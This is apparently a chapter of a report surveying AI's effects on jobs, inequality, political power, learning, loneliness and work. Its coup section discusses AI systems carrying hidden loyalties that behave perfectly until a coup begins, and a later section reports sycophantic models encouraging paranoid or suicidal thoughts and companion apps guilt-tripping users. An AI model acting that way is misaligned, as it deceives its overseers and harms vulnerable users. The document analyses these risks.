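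Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. There are reasons for caution in their own checks. The decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, is 18 percentage points, but only 9 after adjusting for each occupation's share of workers with degrees. In a government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the same comparison gives a gap of only 2 points, which could be chance, against 13 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample leans towards large firms. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Young workers' relative position has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in 2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

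### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Working from home might explain much of the decline in junior hiring. Remote workers are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, which makes beginners a worse investment. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so in a study that looks only at AI, the effects of remote work could easily be mistaken for effects of AI.

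When Lambert and Schindler analysed remote work and AI separately, a large increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits remote work better, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, as the economist David Deming notes in the Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

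Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and the two teams defined "junior" differently. They also found a decline in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, which remote work can't readily explain. Neither team has settled the matter, and remote work and AI may both contribute, because a firm that has divided its office work into tasks for remote staff has made those tasks easier to give to a machine.

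Figures on graduate unemployment cast further doubt on AI as the main cause. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that new graduates had been doing worse relative to other workers for years before firms used much AI, and that only 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. Researchers writing for Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also found that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread, and that remote work contributed to the rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

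The early start is strong evidence that AI isn't the only cause. The comparison with non-graduates is weaker evidence, because AI could be hurting some of them too. In the payroll data, young people in occupations that employ few graduates also did worse if those occupations were exposed to AI. The unemployment rate for all young people combines exposed workers, such as bank tellers, with less exposed ones, such as bricklayers, so an effect on the tellers would barely change it.

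### What the Danish records add

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived.

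Adopting chatbots made almost no difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who use chatbots every day. The work itself did change. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The few who moved to a new occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did.

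These results undercut the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's inference that institutions explain why Denmark and the United States differ. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, where firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones. But firms that had adopted chatbots cut back on young workers no more than firms that hadn't. The two countries seem to differ largely because one research method compares occupations and the other compares users of AI with non-users.

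These findings can all be true. Average pay and hours can hold steady while young applicants struggle, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample and the losses fall on people whom firms never hire. The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, so they miss the coding agents and other autonomous tools that spread later. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses anything that affects both. A firm that has bought no AI might still postpone hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer, or because a rival that uses AI has taken some of its business.

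The evidence leans towards several causes. Remote work and the end of the pandemic boom probably account for much of the decline, and AI for a part that nobody has measured well, so stories about machines taking jobs need care. The cause matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because better management of remote trainees could fix much of the problem, whereas a decline caused by AI would call for more drastic measures.

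These studies provide little evidence about more capable systems, because they cover tools that mostly did parts of a job under a person's supervision. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through the first half of automation and fall during the second, so a researcher who measured only the first half would wrongly predict that wages would keep rising. In Restrepo's model, wages in a profession can also stay good until AI can do every task in it. Optimists and many pessimists would both expect the small effects seen so far.

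### Who would own the machines?

If income moves from wages to capital, its distribution depends on who owns the capital. If everyone held an equal stake in the data centres, the share of income paid as wages could fall to zero without anyone going hungry. But ownership of shares and businesses is far more concentrated than wages are, and many households own little that produces an income.

The shift would also affect governments, because they raise much of their revenue from wages. Imagine a state that takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from capital. If national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it, the state collects 24. If workers receive only 20, revenue drops to 18, just when more people need support. Growth could make up the shortfall. If national income doubles while the labour share falls to 20%, the state collects 36, 12 more than it did originally. Workers' take-home pay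 falls from 42 to 28, so the extra revenue would cover most of their loss. A state is in the most trouble if wages fall several years before the growth arrives, or if the growth happens in another country.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour needed each other. Each extra hammer was worth less without another worker to swing it, while workers became more valuable as hammers multiplied, so they shared in the gains. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, because machines could do the work without people.

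Small differences in returns then grow into large gaps in wealth. If two families start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, but one earns 8% a year and the other 5%, the first will be twice as rich after 25 years and about seventeen times as rich after a century. In a summary of the essay, Patel predicts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would own nearly everything. Poor countries could suffer as well. In the Forethought podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell argues that catch-up growth might end because cheap labour, which has long drawn investment to poorer countries, would no longer be much of an attraction.

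Critics dispute several steps in this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that the labour share must go to zero and that a global tax on capital is the only remedy. He wants to separate questions that the essay combines, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment depreciates and who really pays a tax on capital. Depreciation matters because chips become obsolete within years, so an owner must spend much of the return on replacing them before the fortune can grow.

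The table earlier in this section shows how much the labour share depends on the first of Albrecht's questions. With 99 machines per worker, the labour share is 1% if machines can do everything and 92% if a quarter of the tasks still need people. If some essential work will need people for decades, as Jones and Tonetti believe, we should expect workers to keep a large part of national income during that time. Trammell and Patel's prediction is about what happens once that work no longer needs people.

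Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes a different objection, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could become powerful enough to do everything while property laws stayed the same. He also points out that people found new and valuable work after farming stopped employing most of them. The farming precedent is a weak guide to full automation, which by definition leaves no work that only people can do. His point about property is stronger, because inequality can grow for centuries only if courts enforce the same claims throughout and no government taxes, inflates or confiscates them away.

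### Taxes, public stakes and basic income

Trammell and Patel favour a global progressive tax on capital. Albrecht quotes them as calling it "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The chief objection is that capital can move. If one country taxes data centres heavily, companies may build the next ones across the border. The tax therefore needs international agreement, but every country has an incentive to stay out and offer a lower rate.

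Economists also warn that workers end up paying part of any tax on capital, because less investment means lower wages. That is true while production still needs people. In the table, when machines can do three quarters of the tasks, the wage is 1 if the economy ends up with three machines per worker instead of 4 if it ends up with nine. Under full automation the warning no longer applies, because the wage is 1 in either case. A tax that would be harmful during the transition could therefore be sensible afterwards, which makes the timing hard to get right.

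Governments could instead take a stake in AI. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. A public fund might hold shares in AI companies and data centres and pay every citizen a dividend. The main difficulty is deciding what the fund should pay for its shares. Buying at the market price benefits the fund only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors already expect, while taking the shares for less discourages people from building more data centres. A government that relies on AI dividends would also have a reason to regulate AI companies leniently.

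A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, deals with lost wages most directly. The usual objection is its cost. Giving every person a quarter of average income takes a quarter of national income, before any spending on schools or hospitals, and the taxes to fund it might discourage people from working.

How serious this is depends on when the payments start. Suppose the government in the table's economy wants to keep every worker at the earlier peak wage of 2.25. When machines have just reached three quarters of the tasks, with three machines per worker, topping up the wage from 1 takes 31% of all output. With full automation and 99 machines per worker, the same top-up takes a little over 1%, and it would matter much less if some people stopped working. Basic income therefore takes a much larger share of output in the years before full automation, when people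 would first need it, than in the rich, fully automated economy that its advocates often describe. It also would not help people in countries whose governments have no AI owners to tax.

Governments could also protect wages by slowing automation or reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call the latter "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising even if machines could do everything, and slower automation would bring workers significant gains. But either policy would reduce output, and the loss would grow every year as machines improved. A country that held back alone would also fall increasingly behind its neighbours. Redistributing income instead would leave more to share, but people who lived on transfers rather than wages would depend on whoever controlled the payments, and could no longer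 strike to put pressure on them.

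## Who would gain and lose political power?

Strikes work because employers need their workers. Governments also need taxpayers, clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can pressure a government by withholding their money or work. If AI could do most of that work, whoever controlled the AI would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary people would lose their influence over decades or suddenly.

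### Governments that need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with their interests in two ways. People act on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and they also have influence because governments and markets can't run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state that could do without its people.

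The argument's first premise is that governments invest in people partly because they benefit from it. States built schools and widened the vote when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats educated the workforce for economic reasons, and democracy followed about two generations later. The next premise is that AI will do a growing share of the work and its profits will supply a growing share of tax revenue. Governments would then lose less by neglecting their citizens. The last premise is that votes could not make up for this, because companies that profited from replacing workers would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

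The decline in voters' power might be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with little crime, efficient services and regular elections, in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing ones. Voters would still choose the politicians, but the choice would matter less and less. In a worse version, people would struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

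Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI with oil. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from a resource. Such a government has little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way.

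### What happened in oil states

Oil wealth has led to very different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat throughout. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. If they are right, a ruler with automated police and surveillance would have less reason to share wealth from AI, because he would have less to fear.

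Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, so a simple comparison can mislead. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with a loss of democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that this might be true before the 1970s but has not been true since about 1980. In the earlier period, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, and governments captured it only later. A later reanalysis that filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates supported Andersen and Ross.

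There is stronger evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works like oil, people in autocracies and weak democracies have the most to lose.

Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and it saves the proceeds in a public fund. But it has continued to rely on taxpayers. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the state took in 2,280 billion kroner in 2025, about 30% from oil and gas and 62% from taxes on the rest of the economy. The fund covers 26.8% of spending in the proposed 2026 budget.

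Oil income is also erratic. The same budget put the state's net cash flow from petroleum in 2026 at 521 billion kroner, and by May the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) had raised the estimate to 686 billion. A government with such unpredictable income has good reason to keep its other taxpayers prosperous.

Norway's experience with oil shows that strong institutions can handle a large windfall. But we can't infer from it what would happen if AI generated most of a government's revenue and also did the work of teachers, tax inspectors and soldiers, which oil has never done.

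### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He also expects reversals and sudden breaks, without promising a good outcome, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off serious conflict before anyone has built it.

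This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that each safeguard would itself come under pressure. A government could protect human jobs, for example, but firms that had grown rich by automating would lobby against it. I expect timing to matter a lot, because workers who organise while employers still need them can win laws and ownership stakes that outlast their bargaining power.

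 Those who wait until the work has gone would have much less to bargain with.

Voting may also protect people better than the argument implies. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. A defender could reply that pensioners have working relatives who vote with them, and that human officials and soldiers still carry out what voters decide.

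A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that losing economic power would weaken people politically only slowly, so a coup, propaganda or AI-assisted lobbying would probably disempower them first. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become much easier once people's work has lost its value. Both could be right, but if the reader is right, protecting jobs is the wrong place to start in preventing disempowerment.

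### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to obey them, and officials have to keep the ministries running for the new rulers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let people seize power without anyone else's consent. This would be possible if AI systems flew the drones, read the intercepted messages and ran the ministries, and if they obeyed whoever was in command. A head of government could replace staff with AI loyal only to him. Executives at an AI developer could build hidden loyalties into systems they sold to the army. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves,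 and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each plotter independently has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, a plot of 20 people has about an 82% chance of staying secret, while a plot of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

Even a government that isn't planning a coup has to keep its security forces content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if it does too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken that restraint, and better surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

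AI might not replace enough of the people a coup depends on. Near-human AI can do desk work, but people would still have to guard the prisons, staff the checkpoints and repair the vehicles, at least until robots can. The tasks AI can't do would slow a coup, just as they slow economic growth. A group that controlled communications and intelligence might need far fewer soldiers, but it would still need some, and they could refuse orders.

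A coup that relies on AI also requires the AI to obey. Developers can train systems to refuse unlawful orders, and an army can buy from several suppliers so that no single company could turn all the army's weapons against the state. A system that reliably refused such orders would be a new check on power, perhaps a more reliable one than a frightened conscript. But outsiders would need a way to test for hidden loyalties, and a system that had them might behave perfectly until a coup began.

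Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup, because the argument that one could happen is inferred from how past coups failed. Automating an air force and a few ministries might be enough for a coup, and that could happen while most people still had jobs.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. They call a state that is too strong a despotic Leviathan, and one that is too weak to protect people's rights or provide basic services an absent Leviathan. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor toward either extreme.

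AI could open the way to despotism by making it cheaper to watch people. Police usually review camera footage only after someone reports a crime, because they can't afford to watch all of it. An AI model could watch every camera all the time, and the state could then punish every minor offence. Many laws were never meant to be enforced so strictly. Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police officers mostly let them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the American road-safety regulator made the company recall it in 2022.

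Human officials also use discretion and sometimes refuse to do what they are told. AI officials might apply every rule exactly as written, or exactly as their superiors wished. Bullock and colleagues add that it is unclear whether AI would share human civil servants' loyalties and motives.

The same technology could also weaken the state. Companies and criminals could use AI to design financial structures and false identities that inspectors could not untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could follow. Private organisations that coordinated thousands of agents could outperform public bodies, and people might stop seeing much point in the state.

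Better AI could also make the state fairer. The American tax authority audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its rule-based software to check. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

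The corridor theory is hard to use as a forecast because it fits almost any outcome. If AI could make the state either too strong or too weak, a government can't use the theory alone to decide which danger to prepare for. Both could even happen in the same country, for example if the police had extensive surveillance but the tax office couldn't trace where money went.

Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried out a model for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. Governments may therefore benefit less from AI than its abilities suggest. This is only slightly reassuring, because a police force with a clear task and a large budget could adopt AI faster than the courts and parliaments that are supposed to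 restrain it.

### Persuasion

AI could also change what people want from their governments. The worry is that only a few organisations will control AI systems that persuade better than people do and can hold millions of conversations at once.

There is good evidence for the first of these claims. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These are demanding comparisons, and a donation, unlike a changed answer on a questionnaire, costs the giver money.

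The effect would probably be smaller in an election. People in an experiment have agreed to take part and pay attention, while voters can ignore a campaign's messages, and those who listen often agree already. Voters also hear from the other side, and most have held their views about political parties for longer than their views about a charity they have just heard of. Any effect of a conversation may also fade before polling day.

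Suppose 5% of voters agree to talk to a campaign's AI, the AI changes the votes of 10% of them, and half of that effect fades. The AI would then change 0.25% of votes. That could decide a very close election, but the other side's AI might cancel it out.

Competition between campaigns would not limit the influence of a company that runs a popular AI assistant, because the company already has its users' attention and no opponent takes part in the conversation. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on AI for news, analysis and companionship, so a small change to a system's instructions could slant millions of answers. Journalists and researchers could expose a crude bias by comparing different assistants' answers, and users could switch. A slight bias that varied from person to person would be much harder to detect. Contests with debaters and canvassers reveal little about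 this kind of influence, which would build up over months of ordinary use.

### Countries without computing power

About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI computers is in the United States, and about 15% is in China. The remaining 10% is in the rest of the world, where nearly four fifths of people live. These figures leave out clusters that companies and governments keep secret. They also show where the machines are rather than who controls them, and an American company may own a data centre in another country.

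A country with few computers of its own can rent computing power or pay for access to a foreign model. This is cheap and works well for many purposes, but it becomes risky as the country comes to depend on it. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office all ran on one foreign model, the supplier could raise its prices, or the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access during a trade dispute, and the country would find it hard to switch. Models with published weights reduce this risk, because nobody can recall them, but running them for a whole country still takes a lot of computing power.

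Poor countries are in the weakest position. They could lose investment as cheap labour becomes less valuable, and they have less money to buy access to AI and less influence over the terms. But a country with very few doctors may gain more from a competent AI doctor than a country with plenty, if it has clinics to treat the patients.

Owning the best models may also matter less than using adequate ones widely. Under its "AI Plus" strategy, China aims to build AI into existing industries such as manufacturing and healthcare. Speakers at a 2025 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thought that cheap, "good enough" systems could bring large economic and strategic benefits this way. Other countries could try the same approach, but many lack the reliable electricity and trained staff it requires.

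### Conflict between states

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that advises on defence, describes five problems that AI could create. AI might give one country a decisive new weapon. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing countries' economic and military strength. It could help people without expert training to build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own in ways that nobody controls. The pursuit of AI could also make the world less stable, even if the technology disappointed.

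The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) covers many of the same topics. It summarises the September 2025 meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, was a partner in the event and paid for the work. The summary is a useful guide to what worries such people, but it does not say who held most of the views or estimate how likely any of the dangers are.

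The participants distinguished escalation over AI from escalation through AI. In escalation over AI, a state takes dangerous steps to get ahead of a rival or hold it back, such as sabotaging its data centres or cutting off its supply of chips. This can happen even if the rival's system is less powerful than the state fears. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent lead could start a conflict.

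Several speakers doubted that governments are in a race to build AGI. They thought competition between companies sets the pace, and that governments mostly react to it. In that case, an agreement between the US and China would slow development only if both governments could restrain their own companies.

Escalation through AI occurs when the systems themselves help to cause a conflict, perhaps in cyber operations or by advising commanders. An automated defence system might mistake a routine probe of a military network for an attack and strike back before the two sides' officers had spoken. Keeping people in charge of such decisions would reduce the danger but make a country slower to respond than a rival that had automated them. Each side might then hand more decisions to machines because it expected the other to do so.

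## How would learning, relationships and the place of work in life change?

Like commanders, other people might leave more and more decisions to machines. Students already ask chatbots for answers they once had to work out, and some lonely people talk to a chatbot every day. Researchers have run trials on both habits, though seldom for longer than a few months. Nobody can run a trial of a society in which most people have no job, so the evidence on how that would affect people comes from those who are unemployed, retired or living on unearned income.

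### Learning and skill

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to reduce the thinking a task requires. A shopping list offloads memory, which is harmless because shopping isn't meant to train memory. But a student who asks a chatbot for the answer to a homework problem misses the practice the homework is meant to provide.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used fraction problems to test how people perform after AI help is taken away. In their second experiment, some of the 585 adults had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, and then everyone did three more without help. The AI group solved 71% of the last three, against 77% for the others. The loss was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the assistant, but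 participants chose how to use it, so the two kinds of user may have differed to begin with. The gap was much larger in an earlier experiment, but its rules for excluding participants probably left more weak students in the AI group.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 704 people, which found no clear loss from having AI. The assistant gave a full answer only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of the people who had the assistant and no other intervention ever asked for one. Some participants also got short feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed to the assistant. They asked for fewer answers and did better on the final test. Awarding points for working unaided had no clear effect.

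Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, which could be due to chance. The few who had AI write for them handed in much better essays at first, but had lost that advantage when they wrote without it a week later.

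The most encouraging result comes from teachers who designed their own tools. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build practice tutors, role-playing exercises and coaches that ask questions before giving answers. They randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59), nearly all the courses were in applied science and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

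None of these trials can show what happens when students use chatbots for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for long-term effects in ten years of data from an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Their speed in supervised tests showed no such change, so they had probably been using chatbots rather than getting better at mathematics.

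Students' odds of answering a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25% over the same period, again relative to graph problems. For example, a 70% success rate would fall to about 64%. This is worrying, but it doesn't come from a randomised experiment, and several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted also reached college in these years, although that explains the pattern only if the disruption hurt performance on word problems more than on graph problems.

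Experienced professionals may lose skills too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI. Doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Other changes at the centres might explain the drop. Beginners may be more vulnerable than experts. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better without AI after having used an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not.

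All these studies count weaker unaided performance as a loss. That is less obvious with near-human AI, since few people regret being unable to do long division quickly. But someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, and a lawyer who has never drafted a brief would struggle to judge one. Young people would also have less reason to study if they doubted that a career would follow. On the other hand, near-human AI could give every child a patient private tutor, which would matter most where there are few teachers. Studies of present systems cannot show which effect would be larger.

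### Companions and loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, participants felt less lonely after their daily chat than before it, but the results of longer trials are less encouraging.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment involved 12,365 people, and the AI group also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family. With so many participants, the experiment could detect even small effects. The results also apply more to people who talk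 to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to than to those who seek one out.

In a smaller trial, researchers at the University of British Columbia had 296 new students either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that after two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

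Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what makes people attached to a chatbot. They altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet each week, people who talked to the warm versions grew sadder about their conversations ending and felt less understood. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately warm models created the most attachment, so a developer could not prevent it just by removing the most effusive behaviour.

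Heavy chatbot use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may use chatbots more, and both could be true. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants, in which people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show which caused which. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in which lonely people turned to chatbots and seemed to become lonelier over time.

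AI companions aren't necessarily addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. It also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics to keep users from leaving, such as making them feel guilty when they said goodbye. Developers can remove these tactics, but they lose some engagement by doing so.

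### Sycophancy and serious harm

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. For example, if a man describes a quarrel with his sister to a sycophantic chatbot, it might tell him he was right to be angry. He may then feel better, trust the chatbot more and not call her.

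In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but people rated them more highly and were more inclined to use the AI again. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether this kind of advice helps.

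A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that sycophantic models can encourage paranoid and suicidal thoughts, and cites studies in which 9% of interactions contained harmful responses. The panel refers in one place to "documented deaths" linked to sycophancy, but elsewhere only to court cases alleging that chatbots' failures led to deaths. The second description is safer, because even a chat log in which a model responds terribly to someone in crisis can't establish whether that person would have lived without the chatbot.

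There is good evidence that models sometimes give dangerous answers, but very little about how often those answers lead to serious harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes dependency-like harm as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across whole populations. A more capable companion could increase such harm by remembering everything and always being available. It could also recognise a crisis sooner than a tired friend would, and encourage a lonely user to join a choir. Which of these happens depends heavily on what its developer rewards it for.

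### Do people need paid work?

Losing a job makes people unhappier than the loss of income alone would explain. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought this was because a job also structures the day, brings contact with people outside the family and gives its holder status and a shared purpose. In a direct test published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others about the same amount of money without work. The paid work improved mental well-being, but the money alone did not. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But a refugee camp offers few other ways to fill a day, and the benefits went mainly to men.

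Part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what other people expect. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployed people were less unhappy where more people around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they officially retired. They still had no job, but retired people aren't expected to work.

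People also cope well with money they haven't earned. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, and most kept working. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked just over an hour less a week than a comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell at first, but the benefit faded by the second year.

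None of these people lived in a society where most others had lost their economic role too. The unemployed Germans had working neighbours, the lottery winners could keep their jobs, and the Americans knew the payments would stop. Pensioners can look back on a career, and many have children who work.

The closest precedent may be Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers did less with their free time than when they had jobs. They borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging for loans, and many dropped out of clubs. But they were desperately poor, and they still thought of themselves as unemployed workers. A rich society that no longer expected people to have jobs would differ on both counts.

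Optimists think such a society could be much better than ours. German workers put in more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and fewer than 1,400 today, and hardly anyone wants the old hours back. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in British data that jobless people who started working eight hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who started full-time work. If the work caused the gain, people could keep most of the psychological benefit of employment while working one day a week, and a society could share its remaining jobs among more people.

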